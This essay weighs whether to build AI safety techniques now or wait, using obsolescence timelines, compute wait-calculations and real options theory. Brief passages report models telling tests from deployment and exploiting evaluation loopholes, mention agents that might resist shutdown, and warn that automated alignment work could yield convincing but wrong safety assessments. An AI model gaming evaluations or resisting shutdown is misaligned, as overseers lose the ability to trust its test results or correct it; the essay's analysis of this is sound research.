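# When to invest in AI safety techniques that may be obsolete within a year

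## What makes a safety technique obsolete, and why does it matter now?

An AI safety technique is a method, tool or test for making an AI system behave as intended, or for showing whether it does. Some techniques would work on almost any AI system, but many work only on the kind that companies build today, and that kind keeps changing. Safety researchers and their funders therefore have to decide how much to invest in techniques that may be useless in a year. Engineers and investors have long faced similar decisions about equipment that ages quickly. Unlike that equipment, AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors, which may bring the next kind of system sooner, and they can also do part of the safety research.

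### What a technique can depend on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. Each model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Most leading models share one architecture, or network design, called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of an input.

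The training method is how developers set the model's weights. They start with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Architecture, training method and way of reasoning make up a paradigm, the dominant way of building frontier AI at a given time. Alignment research, a large part of safety research, is work on making models use their abilities in line with human intentions and values.

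A safety technique can depend on any of these layers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a tool that depends on the model family. It examines activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, for signs that someone has altered the model's safety training. The check takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, while behavioural tests take half an hour or far longer. But one stage compares the model with a baseline from the same family, so each new family needs a new baseline. Building a version that works across architectures remains an open problem.

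Other techniques depend on the training method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to the pre-training mix to give a model better tendencies from the start. If a developer stopped using this kind of pre-training, the technique would no longer apply. The dependence is partly deliberate, because fitting a technique to the existing training method keeps its "safety tax" low, meaning it adds little complexity and sacrifices little capability. Developers are more likely to adopt such techniques.

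A change in how models reason may also make a safety technique obsolete. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety toolkit, includes a score for how well models resist attempts to draw them into manipulative behaviour. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, scored 30 to 33%. Many models from later in 2025, when reasoning models spread, scored between 1 and 5%, though scores partly recovered that December. This pattern is consistent with safety training working less well on reasoning models than on chatbots. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups came largely from different companies, some of which may have done less safety training.

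*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques. The techniques that are easiest to adopt, including RLHF, all rely on the standard sequence of pre-training and post-training, and they share almost all the conditions under which they could fail. Techniques that depart from this sequence, such as a proposed "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it, avoid many of those conditions but reduce performance much more. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment. If it is roughly right, changing the standard training sequence could weaken several of the most widely used protections at once.

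### Three ways of losing value

A technique can lose its value because it stops working on new models, the problem it solved goes away, or the same result becomes far easier to produce later.

Safety tests are one technique that can stop working. A test for dangerous behaviour is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested.

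A safety technique can become obsolete because the problem it addresses turns out not to exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, gives an example from the Manhattan Project. Physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, until theoretical analysis ruled it out. Any device for preventing ignition would then have had no purpose. Goal drift, in which a model's aims change because it learns so much while in use, may be a similar case in AI. Shah and colleagues put off direct work on it because they judge that current models learn too weakly in use for the danger to arise. If later models never learn that strongly either, a defence built today would be unnecessary.

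Human feedback shows how a result can become cheaper to produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs people to judge outputs. In a later variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does some or all of the judging according to written principles. Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends a year and a million dollars on human ratings, and that two years later a model can produce equally good ratings in a week for ten thousand dollars. The human ratings would still work, but the team would have paid a hundred times as much as if it had waited.

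Only this last kind of loss, from falling costs, is by itself a reason to wait, because the delay produces the saving. If a technique will stop working next January whatever anyone does, starting in June instead of March loses three months of protection without postponing the failure. The approaching failure is a reason to hurry, or to build something else. Waiting for a problem to disappear on its own similarly leaves people exposed for as long as it lasts. Waiting can still help if it reveals whether the problem is real, but the benefit then comes from the information, which a study may provide sooner. The physicists, for example, learned that the atmosphere was safe by doing the calculation.

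The saving is real only if the automated work is as good. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that it always will be, because alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. AI agents doing these tasks could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even without intending to sabotage the work. Such an assessment may be worse than none, because developers might rely on it to release a dangerous model.

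### Useful life, lead time and need date

A technique's lead time runs from the start of work on it to its first use. Its useful life runs from then until it stops working, people stop needing it, or something better replaces it. The need date is the date by which a protection must be in place to prevent a given harm.

Take a monitoring tool that takes four months to build, for a paradigm with twelve months left. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are illustrative.) The tool enters use at the end of month 4 and stops working at the end of month 12, so it protects for eight months. If the team puts off the start by three months and nothing else changes, the tool protects for five. In general:

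useful life = time left in the paradigm − delay − lead time

If the delay and lead time add up to twelve months or more, the tool would be obsolete by the time it was ready, so there is no point in starting work on it.

Now suppose the need date is the end of month 6, because a company plans to release a model then that could do serious damage without the tool. The latest safe start is the need date minus the lead time, which is the end of month 2. A team that starts at the end of month 5 still gets three months of use from the tool, but only after the model has run unprotected for three months, and those may be the only months that matter if the harm is irreversible. A team that starts today finishes two months before the release. The extra time is useful for testing, but the tool can't prevent this harm before the model is released, so only six of its eight months of life count.

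If a safety tool prevents serious harm for eight months and then fails, that protection alone may justify the cost of building it. Last winter's flu vaccine was likewise worth giving, even though the strain has since changed.

Some of the work may also carry over. When AI feedback replaces human ratings, the ratings become obsolete, but much of the surrounding training process stays in use because the model learns from the new feedback through the same kind of algorithm. Dung and Mai argue for keeping some methods in reserve, such as a design for agents that do not resist being shut down, which developers could adopt if resistance became a serious problem. Shah and colleagues expect that well-aligned systems could help align later ones, so a method that made one generation of models trustworthy enough to do this would have a lasting effect even if it never worked on another model.

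### What AI-accelerated research changes

AI-accelerated R&D is AI research that AI systems speed up by writing code, running experiments or proposing ideas. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff first copied short snippets of code from chatbots, then let agents write and edit whole files, and now delegate hours of work to agents that run code and direct other agents. Its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

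Code is a loose measure of progress, and the best outside estimate of progress itself is much lower. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

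The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, every version of the estimate points to some acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

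This kind of acceleration can shorten all three intervals in the timeline at once. New models and training methods arrive sooner, which cuts useful life. Dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, which brings the need date forward. Agents that write code for a new model can also write code for a safety tool, which cuts lead time. How a team fares depends heavily on whether its lead time shrinks as fast as the other two intervals. The table shows how doubling the speed affects the same illustrative tool.

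| Case | Lead time | Need date | Paradigm ends | Latest start that meets the need date | Useful life if work starts today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 4 months | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 2 | 8 months |
| AI development and safety work both twice as fast | 2 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 1 | 4 months |
| AI development twice as fast, safety work unchanged | 4 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | One month ago | 2 months |

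If everything doubles in speed, the tool still arrives in time, but the team has half as long to decide. If safety work keeps its old pace while everything else doubles, the tool arrives a month late and lasts two months. Shah and colleagues expect something close to the first case for the foreseeable future, because the tasks that AI speeds up first, such as implementing experiments and creating datasets, are common to safety and capabilities research. They find the longer run hard to predict. The fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues are one reason safety work could fall behind.

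However, METR measured how fast models improve, and models can improve a great deal without a change of paradigm. The transformer, for example, dates from 2017 and has outlasted many generations of models. Shah and colleagues expected the current paradigm to continue at least to about 2030, citing the expertise and capital already behind it and the lack of a mature rival. But they define the paradigm very broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms, so even reasoning models count as a continuation of it. A safety technique can therefore stop working without a change of paradigm in their sense. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This suggests that techniques that depend on how models train and reason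 are more likely to become obsolete than techniques that need only a transformer.

### The choice

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. A team or funder considering a safety technique can build it now and accept that it may not be useful for long. It can also build in stages, starting with a prototype or a small study and deciding later whether to finish. Or it can do more general work, such as developing theory and principles of measurement or training researchers, which may remain useful across paradigms but may not be ready when a particular danger arrives. In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed which kinds of work are worth doing long before a danger arrives and which are better left until it is close.

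A team can also wait, hoping that automated research will soon do the same job for less. Researchers have begun to measure the pace of automated research. A team that waits should at least write down the date it will stop waiting, which is the date it will need the technique minus the lead time it expects by then.

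## When does waiting for better tools finish a job sooner?

If tools improve fast enough, a team that starts a job later can finish it first. Astronomers worked out when this happens for large computer calculations, and AI researchers later used the same reasoning to estimate how long a training run should last. The same arithmetic applies to safety research, but the benefit of waiting depends heavily on whether a team can switch to better tools partway through the job.

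### The arithmetic of a long calculation

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) starts from Moore's law, which it takes to mean that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A research group with a large calculation to run and enough money for one computer can buy it today, or wait and buy a faster one for the same price. The group then keeps that machine until the calculation ends.

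Suppose the job would take N months on today's machine, the group waits s months, and computing speed doubles every D months. After the wait, a new machine is 2^(s/D) times as fast as today's. Counting from today, the group finishes at month:

finish = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the job itself. If machine speed doubles every 18 months, a machine bought a month later is about 4% faster. That takes about two weeks off a 12-month job and more than two months off a 60-month job, so the group finishes sooner by waiting that month only if it has the longer job.

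To find the break-even point, differentiate the finish date with respect to the wait:

rate of change = 1 − N × (ln 2/D) × 2^(−s/D)

This is negative at s = 0 only if N is greater than D/ln 2, so a short wait brings the finish forward only for jobs longer than that. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the threshold for an 18-month doubling is about 26 months. The group should start any shorter job at once. Each further month of waiting saves less time than the one before, so if waiting one month doesn't bring the finish forward, waiting longer won't either.

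For a longer job, setting the rate of change to zero gives the best wait:

best wait = (D/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/D)

If the group waits the optimal time before starting, the calculation itself takes D/ln 2, or 26 months here, however large the job is. For a job that would take 41.2 months if started now, the optimal wait is a year, and the group finishes a little over three months sooner than if it had started immediately. For a ten-year job, the group should wait about 40 months and compute for 26, finishing after five and a half years.

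The savings are small for jobs just above the threshold. With a 40-month job, a group that spends 25 months at the beach, as Gottbrath and colleagues cheerfully suggest, finishes at about the same time as one that started immediately. The best wait is about 11 months, and it saves just under three. (The paper says that a ten-month wait saves five months, but its own formula gives 2.8.)

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, reached the same threshold by imagining two competing groups, one that starts at once and one that waits for a faster computer. He called the assumption that the first group never upgrades somewhat unrealistic, and he warned that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. At least one project has applied the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology* reports that the project's calculations fell below the 26-month threshold, so the project was right not to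 wait, and advises buying hardware that is easy to upgrade.

In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle at MIT that shows why upgrades matter. Solving it took about 80 trillion successive squarings. Each squaring needed the previous result, so dividing the work among many machines couldn't speed it up. According to ScienceBlogs (2019), Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years of continuous computing, even if the solver switched to the fastest available computer every year.

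MIT's LCS35 cryptographic puzzle was solved after 20 years. *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, from MIT CSAIL, reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it with an ordinary consumer processor, while a second team used a new squaring algorithm on specialised hardware. Fabrot computed for three years and three months and finished on 15 April 2019, and the second team computed for two months and finished on 10 May (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). The second team therefore started about three years after Fabrot and finished 25 days after him, with about a twentieth of the computing time.

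Both started more than 16 years after Rivest published the puzzle. Someone who began in 1999 and used the same machine throughout might well have lost to them. But a solver can switch machines by copying over just the latest number in the chain, so someone who began in 1999 and moved to the fastest machine every year would have beaten them both.

### How long should a training run last?

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model, because chips and training algorithms keep improving. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report from the research group Epoch AI, considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computation as possible by a deadline. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year, the best run lasts 1/g years.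 This is the same as the astronomers' threshold, since g equals ln 2/D. If a developer's run is longer than that, a competitor can start later and still do more computation by the same date.

The longest training run worth doing depends on what the developer gains by waiting to start. Sevilla and colleagues calculated 3.6 years if only chips improve, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grow. However, if a developer can add chips to a run as new money arrives, growing budgets are no longer a reason to wait. Better algorithms still are, because the training recipe may be largely fixed once the run begins. Epoch added a calculation for this case in May 2026, which gives 10.2 months.

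Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the figure for Epoch AI to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. They estimated that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. The continuous growth rates, ln 3 and ln 1.35, add up to 1.40 per year, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. They left out growing budgets because they think developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. On that trend, it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

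*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentoring programme that paired Epoch researchers with Harvard students, tested the model on 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the model's four limits, 5.4 months.

The reasoning behind them held up much less well. Developers trained on chips that were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly doubled the cost of each unit of computation. If developers had been starting runs later to get better chips, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips, but this pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. The post suggests this is because new chips come out only every year or two, so a short delay usually gains nothing, and because developers can keep using their chips after a run ends, so they lose less by buying them late than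 the model implies. The post gives more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers chose the length of past runs.

A reply from Epoch largely accepted this. Its author thought developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The author still expected an upper limit of about a year to hold, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

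The formula can identify projects that are too long even if it poorly describes how people plan, because someone who starts later with better tools will finish before an overlong project does, whether or not anyone did the calculation. For a safety team, it is probably most useful as a warning against long projects that lock in today's tools.

### Fixed tools and upgradable tools

Now suppose a research team relies on AI tools that double the speed of its work every three months. That is fast, though Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a doubling time of about three months in one measure of research efficiency. Suppose also that the team is considering a project that would take 12 months with today's tools. (The numbers in this example, and in its variations below, are illustrative.)

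With a three-month doubling, the threshold is 3/0.693, or 4.3 months, so the 12-month project is well above it. If the team has to keep the same tools throughout, it should wait 4.4 months and then work for 4.3, finishing at month 8.7 instead of month 12. A team might have to keep the same tools if it is running a long study with an AI assistant and needs early and late results to be comparable.

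Most teams can switch to a better coding agent as soon as one comes out. In that case the work speeds up while it is under way. The team's speed at month t is 2^(t/D) times today's, and adding up the work from the start s to the finish T gives:

(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 2^(s/D)) = N

Solving for the finish date:

T = D × log₂(2^(s/D) + N × ln 2/D)

Here a later start always means a later finish, whatever the values of N and D, because at any moment the team that started early has the same tools as the team that waited and has already done some of the work. If the team starts now, it finishes at month 5.7. If it waits 4.4 months, it finishes at month 7.4, but it uses only 3.0 team-months of work instead of 5.7.

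| Start | Finish, tools fixed at the start | Team-months, tools fixed | Finish, tools upgraded | Team-months, tools upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 12.0 | 12.0 | Month 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Month 2 | Month 9.6 | 7.6 | Month 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Month 4.4 | Month 8.7 | 4.3 | Month 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Month 8 | Month 9.9 | 1.9 | Month 9.6 | 1.6 |

So when a team can upgrade its tools, waiting saves effort but not time. In this example, waiting one month delays the result by about nine days and saves about three weeks of the team's work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgently anyone needs the result and what else the team could do with those three weeks.

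People who apply this reasoning to AI often overlook that a project can upgrade its tools after it starts. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* compares AI projects to a voyage to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years with today's rockets and perhaps fifty with a fusion engine. Later ships would overtake one that left today. One reader replied that the travellers can't fit a new engine on the way, whereas a team working on an AI project can switch to a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

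The Human Genome Project may be an example. According to a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The longest training run*, the project began in 1990 and still had five years to go in 1998, when Craig Venter founded a company to do the job in two years with a faster method. The project adopted the method too, and both finished their first drafts at about the same time.

However, upgrading takes effort. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed to OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing its design during training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed 20% as much training to beat the old one in 98% of games. OpenAI needed the first run to arrive at that design, even though much of the earlier training was, in a sense, wasted.

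Many safety projects will fall between the two halves of the table. A team can move its project towards the upgradable half by keeping the parts that depend on a particular model separate from the rest, so that it can replace only those parts.

### How safety research differs from a calculation

The formulas assume that tools improve on schedule. Suppose the team with fixed tools waits 4.4 months because it expects speeds to double every three months, but they actually double every twelve months. It finishes at month 13.7, nearly two months later than if it had started immediately.

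Recent prices show that AI computing doesn't always get cheaper. By spring 2026 the cost of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A team that had put off a large experiment the previous winter to wait for cheaper chips would have paid more in the spring. In August, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that memory costs would push up the price of Nvidia's AI servers from early 2027. Then in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

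Better tools also don't speed up every part of a project. Suppose the team spends eight of the twelve months recruiting volunteers and waiting for a company to grant access to its model, and no tool shortens either. Only the other four months count towards the 4.3-month threshold, so the team should start now even if it has to keep the same tools throughout.

Unfinished research can be useful, whereas Rivest's puzzle revealed nothing until the last squaring. Half of a set of safety tests may be enough to expose a flaw in a model. In the upgradable example, a team that starts now has done 64% of the project by month 4.4, when the team that waits is just beginning.

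Early work also teaches people how to do later work. One Useful Thing warns of a "learning trap", in which people who wait for AI to do a job never learn enough to direct it or judge its output. Its author spent years building educational games and simulations, then found that AI could do much of what had needed elaborate custom software. In hindsight, some of that work could have waited, but the author could get good games out of an AI only because of the experience of building them by hand.

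The astronomers' calculation also does not include a deadline. Finishing a simulation three months late only delays its results, but a safety team with the same delay may miss the model release it was preparing for.

According to *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, starting a project now is inefficient if researchers could wait for a better tool and still finish before anyone would use the results. The post's example is a study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus, which nobody will be able to reach for a long time. Safety work on the next generation of models can't be put off nearly as long, because its results will be needed much sooner.

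Suppose the need date in the 12-month example is month 7. The team can't meet it with fixed tools, because the earliest possible finish is month 8.7. With upgradable tools, it could start as late as month 3.5 and finish exactly on time. That is later than the month 1.3 implied by today's lead time of 5.7 months, because the lead time shrinks while the team waits. Waiting until month 3.5 would be risky, since it leaves no room for error and depends on tools that don't yet exist.

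Finally, the astronomers could keep their money while they waited for a better computer, but a research team can't store its time. If the team sits idle for 4.4 months, it loses those months even though the later work takes less effort. Waiting makes good use of the team's time only if it has something else worth doing in the meantime.

A team with more than one project can finish them all sooner by starting with the work that better tools would help least. Suppose a team has a technical project that would take 12 months with today's tools, and also has to interview staff at several AI companies, which will take three months however good its tools are. If it does the technical project first, upgrading its tools as it goes, it finishes that at month 5.7 and the interviews at month 8.7. If it does the interviews first, it finishes them at month 3 and the technical project at month 6.8, so both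 are done nearly two months sooner. But the technical project is finished about a month later than it could have been, so this order is a mistake if anyone needs its result before month 6.8.

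## What is it worth to keep the choice open?

The calculations about waiting for better computers assume people know how fast computers will improve. A safety team is often less sure of what is coming. It may not know whether developers will still use today's architecture when its tool is ready, but if it waits a few months, it may find out before it spends the money. Economists use real options theory to value the ability to wait.

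A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make, delay, expand or abandon an investment. A team that could build a tool has the option to wait, but loses it once it starts building. The option value of waiting is how much more the team gains by deciding later, with more information, than by deciding now. If this value is positive, the team should wait, even if the project's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

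Environmental economists were among the first to reason this way. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it in its wild state. Development is permanent, but a society that preserves the area can still develop it later. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

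McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the park afterwards, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin, which they worked out how to calculate. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the whole theory in a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

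### Now, later or a pilot

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting. Waiting loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

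Suppose a team can build a safety tool in three months for $4 million, and the tool works on only one architecture. (The numbers in this example and its later variations are illustrative.) In three months, the team will learn whether developers are keeping that architecture, and there is a 60% chance that they are. If they keep it, the architecture will last until month 18, so a tool started today will be in use for 15 months and provide a benefit worth $10 million. If they drop it, the tool will be worthless.

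If the team builds now, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. If it waits for the news, it builds the tool only if the architecture survives. The tool is then in use for 12 months instead of 15, which cuts the benefit from 10 to 8, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4.

The team can also invest in stages. Suppose it spends 1 on a pilot now, and 3 more to finish the tool if the architecture survives. The tool is ready a month and a half later than if the team had built it straight away, so the benefit is 9. The expected value is 0.6 × (9 − 3) − 1 = 2.6.

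| Plan | Benefit if the architecture survives | Cost if it survives | Cost if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Wait three months | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Start with a pilot | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 |

Compared with building now, waiting saves 4 if the architecture disappears and loses 2 of benefit if it survives. On average, waiting saves 1.6 and loses 1.2, while the pilot saves 1.2 and loses 0.6.

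Waiting is better than building now only if the tool's benefit is still at least 7.3 after the delay. In this example, the benefit falls to 7.3 after four months, so the team shouldn't wait for news that will take longer than that. If AI labour will soon cut the cost of building the tool from 4 to 1, waiting is better as long as the benefit is still at least 4.3, which allows a wait of up to eight and a half months.

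The best plan also depends on how likely the architecture is to survive.

| Chance that the architecture survives | Build now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The team should wait if the chance is below 50%, start with a pilot if it is between 50% and 75%, and build now if it is above 75%. The forecast only has to be precise enough to show which range the chance falls in.

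A tool may also keep some of its value after developers drop the architecture, because older models may stay in use for a while and the team may be able to reuse its data and code. Building now is as good as waiting if the remaining value is 1, and as good as the pilot if it is 1.5, assuming an abandoned pilot leaves nothing useful.

This is why the theory applies mainly to costs that an investor can't recover. McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting would have no value if a firm could always get its money back. Pindyck contrasts a steel plant, which can make only steel, with office equipment, which a firm can resell at a loss. A safety team that hires versatile researchers and writes reusable code therefore has less reason to wait than a team that spends the same sum on a tool for a single model.

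### How far must the benefit exceed the cost?

In the example, the news arrives once and settles the question. McDonald and Siegel studied the case where the value of a project keeps changing unpredictably. Suppose that a project would cost I, and that its benefits would be worth V if the investor went ahead today. V drifts up and down at random, like a share price. The best policy is to wait until V reaches a threshold, V*, and then invest. In Pindyck's notation:

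V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the annual interest rate, and σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year. The cost of delay, δ, is the share of V that the investor gives up for each year without the project. For someone considering buying an apartment building, δ is the annual rent as a share of the building's value. β is calculated from r, σ and δ, and it is greater than 1 whenever δ is positive. The larger β is, the closer the threshold is to the project's cost.

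The formula for V* follows from two conditions. The right to invest is worth a × V^β, where a is a constant. First, the investor must be indifferent at the threshold between holding this right and using it, so a × V*^β = V* − I. Second, the two sides must change at the same rate as V changes, because otherwise the investor would do better with a different threshold. This gives β × a × V*^(β−1) = 1. Multiplying both sides by V*/β gives a × V*^β = V*/β. By the first condition, the left side also equals V* − I, so V*/β = V* − I, and solving for V* gives the formula.

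The table shows V*/I, the minimum ratio of a project's value to its cost at which the investor should go ahead. The interest rate is 4% throughout.

| Cost of delay per year | Volatility 20% | Volatility 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 2.04 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 1.51 |

An investor who loses little by waiting and faces moderate volatility should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel found the same ratio for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values".

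The cost of delay is much higher for a short-lived safety technique. If a technique has two years of use left, putting it off for a year loses about half its benefit, so δ is roughly 50%. At 20% volatility, the team should then go ahead once the benefit exceeds the cost by just 4%. (The formula treats δ as constant, but in practice it rises as the end approaches, which makes waiting even less attractive.)

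McDonald and Siegel also calculated how much the right to invest in a project is worth when the project would only break even today. With an interest rate of 2% and a volatility of about 14%, the right is worth 25 cents per dollar of the project's cost if the investor expects the project's value to stay the same, and 1.4 cents if the investor expects it to fall by 25% a year.

A short useful life therefore lowers both the value of a technique, because there is less time to benefit from it, and the value of waiting. Pindyck notes that as the loss from delay grows, the choice becomes "now or never", and the ordinary comparison of expected benefit and cost applies again. A team with an idea for a short-lived technique should usually start it or drop it rather than save it for next year.

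The exception is a technique whose value is extremely uncertain. At 100% volatility, a typical year's news would raise or lower the estimated benefit by a factor of nearly three. Even with a 50% cost of delay, the team should wait until the benefit is about twice the cost.

An architecture might also disappear suddenly. McDonald and Siegel considered a project whose value may drop to zero at any moment, such as a new product that becomes useless when another firm releases a cheaper or more sophisticated one. This risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so waiting is less valuable. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, volatility is 20% and the team expects no change in the benefit while the architecture survives. Without the risk, the required ratio is 2. If the architecture has a constant risk of disappearing and lasts two years on average, the ratio falls to 1.21.

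In the safety tool example, the risk that developers would drop the architecture was a reason to wait, because the team would soon know whether they had dropped it and could rely on that answer afterwards. If the risk is constant, an architecture that survives one month is just as likely to be dropped the next, so the team learns nothing useful by waiting and loses a month of protection.

*Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that expects a one-time change in tax policy. It makes sense for the firm to stop investing until it knows the outcome, then take up the projects it had put off. A safety team is in a similar position if a particular event, such as the release of a major developer's next model, will soon settle its question. If the team can't name such an event, it probably shouldn't wait for news.

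### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

A team can learn which architecture developers choose by waiting, but someone usually has to try a safety technique to learn whether it works. For example, a team that hopes to detect deception from a model's activations won't find out whether this is possible by leaving the idea alone for six months.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes technical uncertainty from input cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and a firm resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour and materials and the effects of regulation, which change regardless of whether the firm invests.

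Suppose a firm needs $1 to start a project. There is a 50% chance that this will be enough to finish it, and a 50% chance that it will need another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. If the firm had to finish the project, the expected cost would be $3, for an expected loss of 20 cents. Because the firm can quit if the project needs the extra $4, starting is worth 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = 40 cents. Waiting has no value, because the firm can learn whether it needs the extra $4 only by doing the work.

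Uncertainty about input costs, by contrast, favours waiting. Suppose a project costs $3 today and yields $3.20, and next year its cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Building now earns 20 cents. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, earns 60 cents on average (ignoring interest). A safety project that is mostly AI labour faces this kind of uncertainty, since the price of that labour will change whatever the team does.

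The value of waiting depends on what the team is unsure about. In the safety tool example, suppose instead that the architecture is certain to survive, but the technique has only a 60% chance of working. Building now is still worth 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8, down from 2.4, because after three months the team still won't know whether the technique works. The pilot is still worth 2.6 if it reveals whether the technique works.

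Most teams will doubt both that the architecture will survive and that the technique will work. If each has an independent 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%, and building now loses 0.4 on average. Waiting, and building only if the architecture survives, gains 0.5. Starting with a pilot gains 1.2, because the team learns both answers before spending the remaining 3. The team could also wait first and then run a pilot, but by then the benefit is down to 7, and the expected gain is 0.8.

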